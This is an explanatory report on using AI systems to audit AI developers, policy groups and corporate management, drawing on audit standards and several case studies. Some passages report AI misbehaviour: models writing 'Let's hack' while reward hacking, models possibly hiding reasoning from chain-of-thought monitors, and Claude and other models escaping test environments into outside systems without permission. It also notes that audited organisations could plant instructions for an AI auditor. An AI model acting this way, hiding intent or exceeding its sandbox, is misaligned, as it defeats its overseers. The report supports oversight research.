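# AI systems as auditors and overseers of AI developers, policy groups and corporate management: what they would require

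## What an AI auditor of an organisation is, and the argument for having one

An AI auditor is an AI system that gathers and weighs evidence about an organisation and reports its findings. It examines the decisions people there make, the records they keep and the claims they make to outsiders. Some researchers propose using such systems on critical organisations, those whose misconduct or error could cause large and hard-to-reverse harm. Companies that build advanced AI are the usual example, but the same reasoning extends to policy groups (the think tanks, advisory bodies, campaign groups and government teams that shape public decisions) and to the top management of large firms. The idea borrows from financial auditing, in which outsiders read confidential books and publish a conclusion that investors can use, except that a machine does the reading and much of the judging.

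### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is an examination of an organisation's conduct, records or claims against a stated standard. The auditor is someone other than the people responsible for what is examined, and reports to a party that relies on the result. This definition follows the practice of national audit offices, whose international body, INTOSAI, sets out the basic elements in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). An audit has at least three parties: the audited organisation, the auditor and the relying party, which may be a regulator, a board, a rival, an investor or the public.

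Two of the three parties can belong to the same company. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, counts management and the board as separate parties because management runs the operations being examined, while the board is responsible for the whole organisation. In an audit of top management, the board can therefore be the relying party.

An audit also needs a criterion, the rule or claim against which the auditor judges conduct. INTOSAI expects criteria to be relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective, and to be available to those who rely on the audit. Without a criterion, an auditor can only offer an opinion of the organisation that others cannot check.

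INTOSAI distinguishes audit engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the organisation measures itself and the auditor tests the result. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. An AI developer that publishes a safety claim has set up something close to an attestation engagement, while a board that wants to know how its executives reach decisions needs direct reporting. Audits also differ in the strength of their conclusions. "Reasonable assurance" is a positive statement that the organisation does or does not comply. "Limited assurance" is the weaker statement that the auditor found nothing to suggest a breach. INTOSAI adds that no audit gives absolute assurance, so it would be unfair to expect certainty from an AI auditor, but the people relying on an audit should know how much assurance it gives them.

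### Oversight, model testing and audit software

An AI auditor would run on a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it and is then trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. It might open a file, read it, decide what to look at next, and run a search or some code. This lets an agent follow evidence from one file to another in an archive, whereas a plain chatbot can only comment on the pages someone gives it.

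An auditor reports on an organisation, and somebody else decides what to do. Oversight is continuing supervision that includes some power to question, correct or stop what the organisation does. An AI overseer is an AI system that watches an organisation continuously and may have powers beyond reporting, such as blocking a payment or halting a project. The difference matters because people can dispute a mistaken report before anyone acts on it, but they may discover a mistaken intervention only after it has taken effect.

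AI researchers often use the word "auditor" for something that evaluates a model, not an organisation. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), for example, the auditor is an AI system instructed to draw a specific behaviour out of another AI model, such as getting a coding agent to build something harmful by presenting it as an ordinary part of a legitimate job. An audit of the company that made the model examines what its staff did, what they knew and whether they kept to their own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that model testing cannot replace an audit of the organisation because risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and because a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer. The paper calls judging the whole from one component an "abstraction error".

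An AI auditor chooses what to look for, decides what the evidence shows and writes the findings. Software that helps a human auditor, such as a program that sorts invoices or finds every email about a contract, leaves the judgement to the person who signs the report. In practice the boundary is unclear. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal relies on human auditors, suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for those auditors to see, which would leave part of the judgement to the AI even though a person signs the report.

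### Forethought's design

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research group Forethought, gives the plainest description of an AI auditor at work, under the name "confidential monitoring and verification". It is part of *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series about tools that near-term AI could make possible. The sketch starts from a common problem in which organisation A wants to convince organisation B of something about its own work, but the proof is in files that A cannot show to B.

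The two organisations jointly engage an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then writes a two-part report, giving its conclusions on the questions and then how satisfied it is with its access, including whether it ran into attempts to distort its conclusions. Both organisations receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes A's data from the servers.

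The two most important features of this design are that A and B engage the auditor together and that the auditor reports what access it had. Joint engagement means that B does not have to accept an inspector of A's choosing, and A does not have to open its files to questions it never agreed to. Without the report on access, B cannot tell whether "no violation found" follows a full reading of the records or a reading of only what A chose to upload.

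Forethought suggests that the auditor reason by mapping competing hypotheses and how far each piece of evidence supports them, and that agents probe the data. More ambitious versions would use secure hardware, so that neither side had to trust the auditor's operator, or even send robots to visit A's offices and interview its employees. Forethought considers the technology difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It guesses, with low confidence, at three modest early uses: checking that documents withheld from a lawsuit are privileged, showing investors that a firm is viable without sharing its detailed accounts, and proving that goods come from ethical sources without naming the suppliers. It also proposes building a prototype that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit, since a determined organisation could give the auditor a false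 archive.

The argument for AI auditors is that many agreements never happen because nobody could check that they were being kept. Forethought worries in particular that competition pushes AI developers to move as fast as possible, even when all of them might prefer more caution. Developers would find it easier to accept a limit if each could confirm that the others were keeping to it. Forethought's sketch of AI-assisted democratic oversight applies similar methods to public institutions, for the public's benefit.

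### The case for a machine as inspector

Forethought's design would also work with a human accountant as the auditor, but more slowly. The researcher Ozzie Gooen makes the most direct argument for preferring an AI in a 2024 essay supporting what he calls AI-assisted governance.

Gooen argues that a small number of leaders in government and business have a disproportionate influence on events, so better checks on them are worth more than the same effort spread over the population. Supervising these leaders closely would take a lot of labour and intrude on their privacy, and few executives would agree to have other people watch them around the clock. An AI system could read far more than any team of human inspectors, and its designers could limit it to reporting serious problems.

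Gooen's second reason is that an AI inspector can itself be inspected in ways that no person would tolerate or could undergo. Human inspectors need inspecting too, and adding more human supervisors only moves the problem up a level. Evaluators can test an AI inspector at length before it starts and monitor it constantly afterwards, without seeing the secrets it reads. They can also give it the same file twice with one fact changed and compare the answers, which is impossible with a human auditor who remembers the first reading. Gooen favours weaker, tightly restricted systems for the job because they are easier to oversee. He also expects people and machines to fail in different ways, so that few schemes would get past both.

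Gooen imagines organisations that are 99.99% reliable against corruption or lying, and doubts that human supervision alone could hold a team of 20 people to that standard. If the figure means a 99.99% chance that nobody on the team takes a bribe in a given year, and lapses are independent, each person's chance of taking one must be about 1 in 200,000 a year. Gooen would have governments write such targets into regulation. AI companies would have to meet a first standard of integrity before they were allowed to develop more dangerous systems, so they would build better governance tools to qualify. Regulators and auditors would then adopt those tools, and the standard would rise again.

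The strongest of these reasons is the capacity to read at scale, because the volume of material is the main limit on human inspectors. Evaluators can indeed test an AI auditor, but the tests are informative only to the extent that they resemble its real work. The 99.99% figure is an aspiration, and Gooen offers no measurement to support it. He also discusses objections, including the danger that people would trust such tools too much.

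### An example: training on written reasoning

This report uses one example throughout to test the idea of an AI auditor, an AI developer's claim that it does not train its models on their written reasoning.

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes why this text is useful for safety. Developers improve such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scoring program (the reward function) grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program grades only the final result, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may openly state an intention to cheat. Misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a second program can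 read this text and raise an alarm.

Grading the reasoning itself puts this at risk. A model that loses points for writing down a bad intention may stop having the intention or may only stop writing it down, and the training score is the same either way. The claim therefore means that the model still learns to reason, but no reward, penalty or filter in its training depends on what the chain of thought contains.

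Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this claim with two exceptions in a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Some example data from earlier models had passed through filters with access to chains of thought. A technical error had also given reward code access to them in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks or a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had affected the finished model.

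The safety research organisation Redwood Research examined the episode in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected two earlier models, and a separate error had exposed chains of thought in less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood Research judged that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error, if the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. At a fault rate of 0.01%, the same check would find a problem only about once in 100 attempts. Another check, which can be automated, is to change only the reasoning and see whether the score changes.

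So a developer can make the claim sincerely and be wrong. The code and logs contain evidence of whether it is true, but outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake and argued that it had done little damage. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed, but added that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that the company was reporting selectively, as a rival or regulator may have to. Tests on the models could not settle the matter either. OpenAI's measure of how readable the reasoning was had stayed fairly constant, but this could also happen if a model had learned to leave out only a rare and alarming kind of remark.

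An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promise about training, but this does not establish that the model is safe. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A model's reasoning can become less informative for other reasons even if the developer keeps its promise.

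### The argument in seven premises

The case for relying on an AI auditor can be stated in seven premises, each a requirement that the auditor and its surroundings must meet.

1. The conduct that matters can be put as questions that evidence can answer.
2. The auditor sees enough of the evidence to answer them.
3. The auditor reveals its answers and nothing else.
4. Its errors are few, and someone has measured them.
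5. The audited organisation cannot steer it.
6. No party with an interest in the result controls it.
7. Someone answerable acts on its findings.

If all seven claims hold, a relying party can base decisions on the report rather than on the organisation's word, and the organisation can accept inspection without giving up its secrets. The conclusion depends on every one of them, as the claim about written reasoning shows.

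An auditor needs a specific claim to check, such as "No reward function received chain-of-thought text in the runs that produced this model", rather than "We train our models responsibly". Even with the specific claim, somebody must decide whether a filter on example data counts as a breach. The auditor also needs complete access. If it read the reward code for every area except the three with the fault, it could truthfully report that it had found no violation and still miss the fault. But complete access includes files that contain trade secrets, and a company will not open these to an auditor that might leak them. OpenAI, for example, left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of its account because that information is commercially sensitive.

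An AI auditor must be accurate, and its error rates must be known. It can wrongly accuse a developer of something the developer did not do, or it can fail to report a fault in a training process. A regulator that does not know how often each error occurs cannot tell how far to trust the auditor's report. The error rates must also hold when the organisation is trying to change the result. A language model takes in its evidence as text, and the audited organisation wrote most of that text, so it has many opportunities to plant misleading explanations or even instructions for the auditor.

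An organisation can steer an auditor through the records it supplies during the audit. A separate danger is that it controls the auditor because it built, chose or pays for it. This danger is acute with AI developers, because the companies best able to build a capable auditor are the companies under audit and their rivals. Even a correct, confidential and independent finding changes nothing if it doesn't reach anyone with the authority to act, or if a penalty follows automatically and no person has to defend it.

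Because the argument needs all seven premises to be true, it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48%. An AI system can still be useful if one premise fails. A system with unmeasured errors can still point a human auditor to the right documents, and one that leaks information can still read records that the organisation is willing to publish. In those cases, the relying party must base its confidence on something other than the system's report.

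## What there is to check in AI developers, policy groups and corporate management

An AI auditor is useful only if it can use evidence to answer questions about the conduct that matters. Whether it can depends more on the question than on the kind of organisation. For example, an auditor can usually tell from records whether a company held a safety review before it released a model, but honest experts can read the same records and disagree about whether the release was wise.

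### What makes a criterion auditable

A criterion is auditable if it is stated before the auditor examines the evidence, it refers to facts that leave traces, and two competent auditors applying it would reach the same result.

Stating the criterion in advance stops both sides from fitting it to the outcome. Otherwise an organisation in trouble can say its promise meant something narrower, and a suspicious auditor can pick whichever standard confirms the suspicion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI developers borrow the scientific practice of pre-registration, fixing the questions, measurements and threshold for success before they see any results.

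Traces include log entries, signed minutes, payments and document version histories. A remark in a corridor leaves no trace except in people's memories. Organisations can create traces by requiring a written reason for every important decision, or destroy them by deleting messages after 30 days.

The need for agreement comes from ordinary auditing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for accountants who audit something other than past accounts. Under its *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a criterion is reliable if different practitioners get reasonably consistent results with it in similar circumstances, and vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. For rules taken from law, ICAEW says a rule is probably too vague to audit against if two materially different accounts of the same facts could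 both count as properly prepared under it. Management must then write down how it has interpreted the rule, and the auditor uses that document alongside the rule.

Even a precise criterion can measure the wrong thing. ICAEW gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Two auditors would agree on either number, but one measure could improve while the other worsened. This is one reason it matters who picks the criterion. IAASB considers an audit more likely to serve a rational purpose if the people who will use the report helped choose the criterion.

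Researchers can test agreement by giving the same files to several auditors, but the raw percentage is misleading when breaches are rare. Two auditors who each flag 5% of files at random will agree on 90.5% of the files (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. At those rates, observed agreement of 92% would score only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests of AI auditors should also compare different models, or a model with a person, because two copies of one model may agree on a criterion that nobody else could apply.

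The IAASB and ICAEW both treat a matter that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance as unsuitable for limited assurance, a weaker form of audit. A developer's promise to "act responsibly" is too vague for reasonable assurance, so the developer can't solve the problem by asking for limited assurance instead.

### Factual, procedural and evaluative questions

Factual questions are about what happened, such as whether a training run used particular data or a donor paid for a particular paper. Procedural questions are about whether the organisation took a step that a rule required, such as holding a review before a release. Evaluative questions are about whether the conduct was good enough, such as whether a decision was prudent or a price was fair.

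These questions normally get harder in that order. To answer a procedural question, the auditor must establish the facts and then decide whether they satisfy the rule. A calendar entry may prove that a review meeting took place, but if the meeting lasted five minutes and came after the press release, the auditor has to decide whether it counts as a review. To answer an evaluative question, the auditor also needs a standard of good conduct and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The auditor often already knows how things turned out, which makes it hard to judge fairly what people could have foreseen.

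The most important exception is a factual claim that something never happened, such as "We have never trained on customers' private messages." One record can refute this claim, but an auditor needs practically all the records to confirm it. Many procedural questions are easier to answer.

If an organisation decides in advance what prudence requires, whether it acted prudently becomes partly a question of fact and procedure. A developer might commit in writing to delay a release if a model scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, and to let only a named committee approve exceptions. An auditor can then check the score and any approval. Whether the threshold was sensible remains a matter of judgement, but experts can debate it in public before anyone has a financial stake in a particular model.

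This conversion has drawbacks. IAASB allows an audit to cover only the aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria, though the report may need to explain that it does not cover the whole. An organisation can exploit this by submitting only its strongest areas for audit. IAASB gives the example of a company that reports on a few environmental programmes with good outcomes but leaves out more significant ones that do worse. Brundage and colleagues also warn that people who must meet a measure can start to work for the measure and neglect its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

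### AI developers

The idea of auditing an AI developer's conduct as well as its models dates from at least 2023, when Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* distinguished tests of AI systems from audits of how a company designs its training, decides who can access its systems, protects them and governs itself. The table gives examples of questions in four areas. A model's weights, mentioned under security, are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

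| Area | Factual | Procedural | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claims | Did any reward code receive the model's written reasoning? | Did staff run the checks that company policy requires? | How far does an error weaken the safety claim? |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Which unreleased models do staff use, and with what permissions? | Did anyone assess the risks before staff got access? | Are the restrictions tight enough? |
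| Security | Which accounts can copy the weights? | Did the company close the accounts of departing staff on time? | Would the defences stop a well-funded thief? |
| Release decisions | What did the test results show on the day of release? | Did the required people approve it? | Was it prudent to release? |

Internal use needs checking because a developer's public product may be its best-behaved system. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than anything they sell. An accurate audit of the flagship product can still miss a riskier system. Similarly, a company may secure its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

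To review a release decision, an auditor can use checklists, minutes, test results and messages in which staff raised concerns to compare what the policy required with what people did. It should also check whether the company released the same version it tested, a check that is easy to overlook. Changing a filter or giving a system permission to use a new tool can make it behave differently even though its weights are the same.

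Good audit criteria are harder to find than records. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had produced a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set for advanced AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover the first two only in part and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. So for now, an auditor would have to rely heavily on what each company has promised.

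### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the largest American developers agreed to a common outline of what they should check. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

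1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
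4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to the National Law Review, it contains no qualifications for auditors, no definition of independence, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. It also leaves open what a board committee must do after a serious finding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may offer them, but the argument is sound. The accord also leaves the companies to decide who appoints the auditor, an issue important enough to need separate treatment.

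Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says each company will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The statement names SpaceX where the accord named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

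Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it writes the standards the auditor is supposed to judge it against. "Operating as intended" is also too vague by ICAEW's test. Developers with strict controls and developers with weak ones could both get a favourable report, as long as each had intended the controls it has. Auditors can test whether a control is operating as intended only when the company has written down what the control should detect, how quickly, and how often it may fail.

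Recent incidents are a good test of the three kinds of question. Before the accord, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Whether a model entered an outside system is a factual question, which an auditor can answer from network logs at either end. Whether staff checked the isolation of the test environment beforehand, or told the affected organisation promptly, is a procedural question, which has a clear answer only if the company had a rule about it.

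Whether the isolation was good enough is a matter of judgment. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack something, and a stricter environment may make the test less realistic. The word "unintended" makes the judgment harder, because the company did intend the model to attack some targets. If the company never recorded which ones, the auditor has to ask people afterwards what it intended, and they have a reason to remember this favourably. If the company had fixed a list of permitted network addresses before the test, the auditor could mostly settle what was unintended by checking whether the model contacted any others. People could still disagree about whether the company should have allowed any internet connection during the test.

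### Policy groups

A policy group mostly produces statements, and an auditor can check whether they are true. It is easier, and often more revealing, to check who paid for the work, whether the published advice matches what the group knew, and whether the group had good reason to withhold the documents it did not release.

A policy group's funding is largely a factual question. An auditor with access to bank records and correspondence can compare actual donors with disclosed ones, and can see whether a donor received a draft and whether the conclusions changed afterwards. If the group requires authors to declare their interests, compliance is a procedural question. It is much harder to establish whether the money influenced the conclusions, because a donor may support a think tank that already held an opinion that suited the donor, and the records would look much the same in either case.

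Forethought's proposal for the second matter is called structured transparency for democratic oversight. It is meant for public institutions, which may not want anyone to check them. In the simpler version, an oversight body that already has a right to an institution's records uses AI to read far more of them, and people still review the most important findings. The more ambitious version runs continuously:

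1. The institution regularly deposits its operational records in a secure environment run by or for the oversight body. Nobody has routine access to the contents.
2. The system collects the institution's public output, such as press releases, budgets and regulatory filings, in a searchable database.
3. It compares the public claims with the internal records and marks mismatches, along with decisions that broke normal procedure.
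4. It investigates the possible problems further and passes on only those that are large enough and well enough supported.
5. People at the oversight body receive the findings without the underlying records. Whether anyone should see the records is a separate decision.

Forethought gives the British Post Office as an example of what such a system might prevent. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls caused by faults in its accounting software, Horizon. It told courts and the public that the software was reliable, while its own files and its supplier's contained reports of errors. Language models are good at comparing this sort of claim with the files, although an institution that knows they will do so may start to write its files differently.

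The design is a proposal and has no field results. Forethought thinks that current systems can do the basic comparison but may raise too many false alarms when they read very large amounts of data. Because a false accusation could do serious damage, it suggests letting the institution reply with further evidence. It also warns that someone could use the system to disgrace a department with a normal error rate. If a department makes 10,000 checkable statements a year and 1% are wrong, an opponent can publish a list of 100 false statements, which readers can't properly judge without the error rate for comparable departments.

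Forethought suggests starting with smaller tools. One is a tracker that compares agencies' public statements about their performance and spending with published statistics, budgets and their own earlier statements, beginning with a single policy area. It requires no permission, but it can't detect a false claim when the contrary evidence is secret. Developers could also test the comparison on old cases whose internal documents have since become public, such as the emails of the failed energy company Enron.

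Another tool would check whether American federal agencies have properly withheld documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies can refuse to release records that fall under specified exemptions, including those for national security, personal privacy and internal deliberations. The tool would read the withheld documents inside the secure system of an Inspector General, an official who investigates the agency from within and already has legal access to its records. It would then report whether the agency had applied each exemption properly. Some errors are easy to identify, such as using the exemption for deliberations before a decision to withhold a document written after it. Deciding whether a disclosure would harm national security requires judgment, and the agency will usually know more about the question than the auditor.

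### AI checks on legislators and public spending

People already use AI to check public officials, mostly on factual questions and with public data. In Brazil, volunteers began Operação Serenata de Amor in 2016 to examine the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress. Their program, Rosie, looked for unusually expensive meals, same-day claims from places too far apart to visit in one day, and receipts from businesses with irregular registrations. It posted suspicious claims on Twitter for the public to look into. The volunteers reported hundreds of claims to the house, and some members paid money back.

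Brazil's federal auditors use a tool called Alice that reads new public tenders every day and emails the auditors about possible irregularities. They can then question a contract before the government spends the money, and agencies have suspended or cancelled some tenders as a result.

The news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database that uses AI to transcribe California legislative hearings and links them to votes, lobbying and campaign donations. In 2024, its reporters used it to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average. Many bills failed because members didn't vote at all, which has the same effect as a "no" vote but is less conspicuous.

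These projects show that software can find things in public records that people had missed. They provide less evidence about an auditor that reads confidential files and judges conduct. Rosie's tests were statistical rules about receipts, and a member with an odd receipt may have a good explanation. The number of claims a program flags as suspicious doesn't measure its accuracy, which depends on how many of those claims were innocent and how many improper ones it missed. CalMatters established a fact about voting and left readers and voters to decide whether the members were dodging responsibility.

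### Opinion, conduct and political bias

An auditor can check a policy group's conduct, but it cannot check the group's opinions in the same way. For example, "A carbon tax would do more good than harm" combines a forecast with a judgement about whose gains and losses matter most, and no file in the group's office can show that it is false. The IAASB expects less objective evidence about the future than about the past, and no evidence settles how to weigh a poor household's losses against a future generation's gains. An auditor that reported this claim as an error would be taking part in the policy debate.

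An AI auditor can examine how a policy group reached its opinion on a tax. It can check whether the group left out a result from its own study that counted against the opinion, whether it quoted its source accurately, and whether it told a minister that the evidence was strong after its analysts had written that it was weak. These checks don't establish whether the group is right about the tax.

Political bias would do the most damage where the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an auditor examines 400 debatable statements from each of two equally careful groups. It reports 20 of the first group's statements (5%) as misleading and 40 of the second's (10%), because it finds the second group's politics less plausible. The public will conclude that the second group is twice as dishonest, and each of the 60 findings may look reasonable by itself. Bias can also affect which statements the auditor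 checks, so restricting it to factual questions doesn't remove the problem.

One way to test an AI auditor for bias is to give it pairs of files that differ only in the group's name and the political direction of its advice, then compare the findings. This can reveal a bias, but it won't show which finding was right. Choosing statements at random, or by a rule fixed in advance, addresses bias in which ones are checked.

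The British government's dossier of September 2002 on Iraq's weapons shows how hard it can be to separate conduct from opinion. It claimed that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. An official review led by Lord Butler in 2004 compared the dossier with the confidential intelligence assessments behind it, and found that the dossier did not make clear the assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The review also concluded that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what sort of weapons it was thought to refer to.

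An AI auditor with both sets of documents could have found the missing warnings within minutes, since whether they were left out is a factual question. Checking whether procedure was followed would have given false reassurance, because the chairman of the government's main intelligence committee had taken responsibility for the text. Whether the omissions misled the public is an evaluative question. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but many critics of the war disagreed. The underlying intelligence was also wrong, so a dossier that repeated every internal warning would have passed a consistency check and still described weapons that did not exist.

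### Corporate management

In a large company, the board gets most of its information about managers from the managers themselves. Managers can exploit this through three kinds of misconduct: making deals in which they have a private interest, giving the board misleading reports, and ignoring warnings they receive.

Related-party transactions, deals in which someone at the company has a private interest, raise all three kinds of question. Whether the finance director owns part of a supplier is a factual question, whether directors without an interest approved the contract is a procedural one, and whether the price was fair is an evaluative one. Enron shows why approval isn't enough. Its board knew that the finance director, Andrew Fastow, would run partnerships that did business with the company, and in 1999 it waived the company's code of conduct to allow this. A check for board approval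 would have found that approval in the minutes, yet the partnerships earned Fastow tens of millions of dollars and helped to hide Enron's losses.

An auditor can check whether managers misled the board by comparing the papers that directors received with what the managers had in their own files at the time. Omissions are difficult to judge because managers must leave out nearly everything, so the auditor has to decide whether a missing fact would have changed the directors' view. Ignored warnings are easier to trace, because complaint systems and emails record who received a warning, when, and what they did next. But a large company receives thousands of warnings, and the important one is much easier to recognize after an accident.

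Directors' legal duty to monitor their companies is a useful source of criteria. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the duty goes back to a 1996 decision about the health company Caremark. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court said that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it. In 2023 a Delaware court held that senior executives also have a duty of oversight.

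The first kind of breach is largely procedural. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products had killed three people. They obtained board records showing that the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, although managers had received reports of bacteria in the factories. The court allowed the case to go ahead. An AI auditor could look for the same gaps in a board's agendas and minutes before anyone was hurt, without having to predict an outbreak.

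The second kind involves intent, because directors must have known they were failing in their duty. Intent leaves only indirect traces. An email that reads "let's not take this to the board yet" may come from a manager who is hiding a problem or one waiting for a second test result. Courts hear witnesses and lawyers on both sides and still find intent difficult to judge. An auditor that reads only documents would do better to report what the manager knew, when, and who else knew, and leave the motive to people who can question the manager.

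Business judgement is hard to audit for a different reason. If directors had no personal interest in a decision, informed themselves and acted in good faith, Delaware's courts presume the decision was legitimate, even if it turned out badly. Without this protection, directors would avoid worthwhile risks for fear that a judge would later call them reckless. In effect, the courts examine how directors made a decision instead of whether it was wise. An AI auditor has at least as much reason to do the same, since it knows less about the business than the directors and judges their decision already knowing how it turned out.

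Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that few pilots knew about had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Brundage and colleagues cite the disasters as a warning about companies that certify their own products under commercial pressure. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety, and in 2021 a Delaware court let their claim proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial.

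Before the first crash, an auditor could have answered the factual and procedural questions: which committee was responsible for safety, how often the board discussed it, and which reports reached the board. Whether it was prudent to keep the aircraft flying between the two crashes is an evaluative question. After the first crash, the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It still allowed the aircraft to fly while Boeing worked on a fix. An AI auditor with access to this estimate could have made sure that the directors saw it. People who could be held accountable for the decision would still have had to decide how many months of flying were acceptable at that risk.

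## What the auditor must see, and how it could know what is missing

An auditor could have shown Boeing's directors the regulator's crash estimate only if it had the document or a reason to ask for it. A precise question can go unanswered because the evidence is somewhere the auditor can't look, and the auditor may not notice that anything is missing.

### Access, completeness and provenance

Any one of access, completeness and provenance can fail while the other two hold. Access is what the auditor can open, search, run and ask about. Completeness means that the records shown to the auditor include everything relevant. Provenance is where a record came from and whether anyone altered it before it reached the auditor.

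Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that no reward code received a model's written reasoning. Access fails if the developer hands over all its reward code, unaltered, but only as text on a screen, because the auditor can't run the code to see whether changing the reasoning in a transcript changes the score. Completeness fails if the auditor can run and search everything on the main servers, but one research team keeps its code on a different system. Provenance fails if the auditor has every log and can question anyone, but an engineer edited the logs last week to match the company's policy.

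An auditor normally knows when access has failed, because somebody turned down a request. Missing or altered records may give no sign at all.

### Too little intelligence or too little access

An auditor may also have the right files and fail to understand them. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a reward function takes the model's reasoning as input, because the transcript passes through 20,000 lines of shared code first. A better programmer could work it out from the same files, so the auditor lacks intelligence. But if the answer depends on a setting that someone typed in when launching the job and nobody saved, the auditor lacks access, because nobody could work out the answer from those files.

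An auditor can tell whether it lacks evidence or intelligence by checking whether two incompatible accounts of what happened both fit everything in the file. If they do, more reasoning won't show which is true. Better models will leave fewer questions unanswered for lack of intelligence, but they can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

A more capable auditor is better at noticing what ought to exist. It may notice that an email mentions an attachment that isn't there, that a document goes from version 5 to version 7, or that the minutes of a monthly meeting skip March. It can then ask the company for what is missing. Its report should explain why each open question remains unanswered, because the relying party can hire a better auditor if this one couldn't follow the code, whereas a failure to keep launch settings is a finding about the company.

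### What there is to read

Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine but report to its board, have faced the question of access for decades. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply their practice to AI developers and sort the evidence into four kinds:

- Structural information covers how the company is meant to be governed, such as organisation charts, board minutes and safety policies.
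- Procedural information covers how staff are meant to carry out those policies, such as written procedures, system documentation and evaluation methods.
- Operational information covers what people do in practice. It includes interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which staff take the auditor through a task step by step.
- Technical information includes model weights, test results, system logs, training procedures and code.

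Items later in the list are riskier for companies to disclose. Leaked board minutes might embarrass a company, while stolen weights could do great harm. But the later items also provide most of the evidence about conduct. Without operational information, an auditor can confirm that a control exists and is well designed, but not that anyone uses it. Without technical information, it can't give assurance about models and can give only weak assurance about the systems around them.

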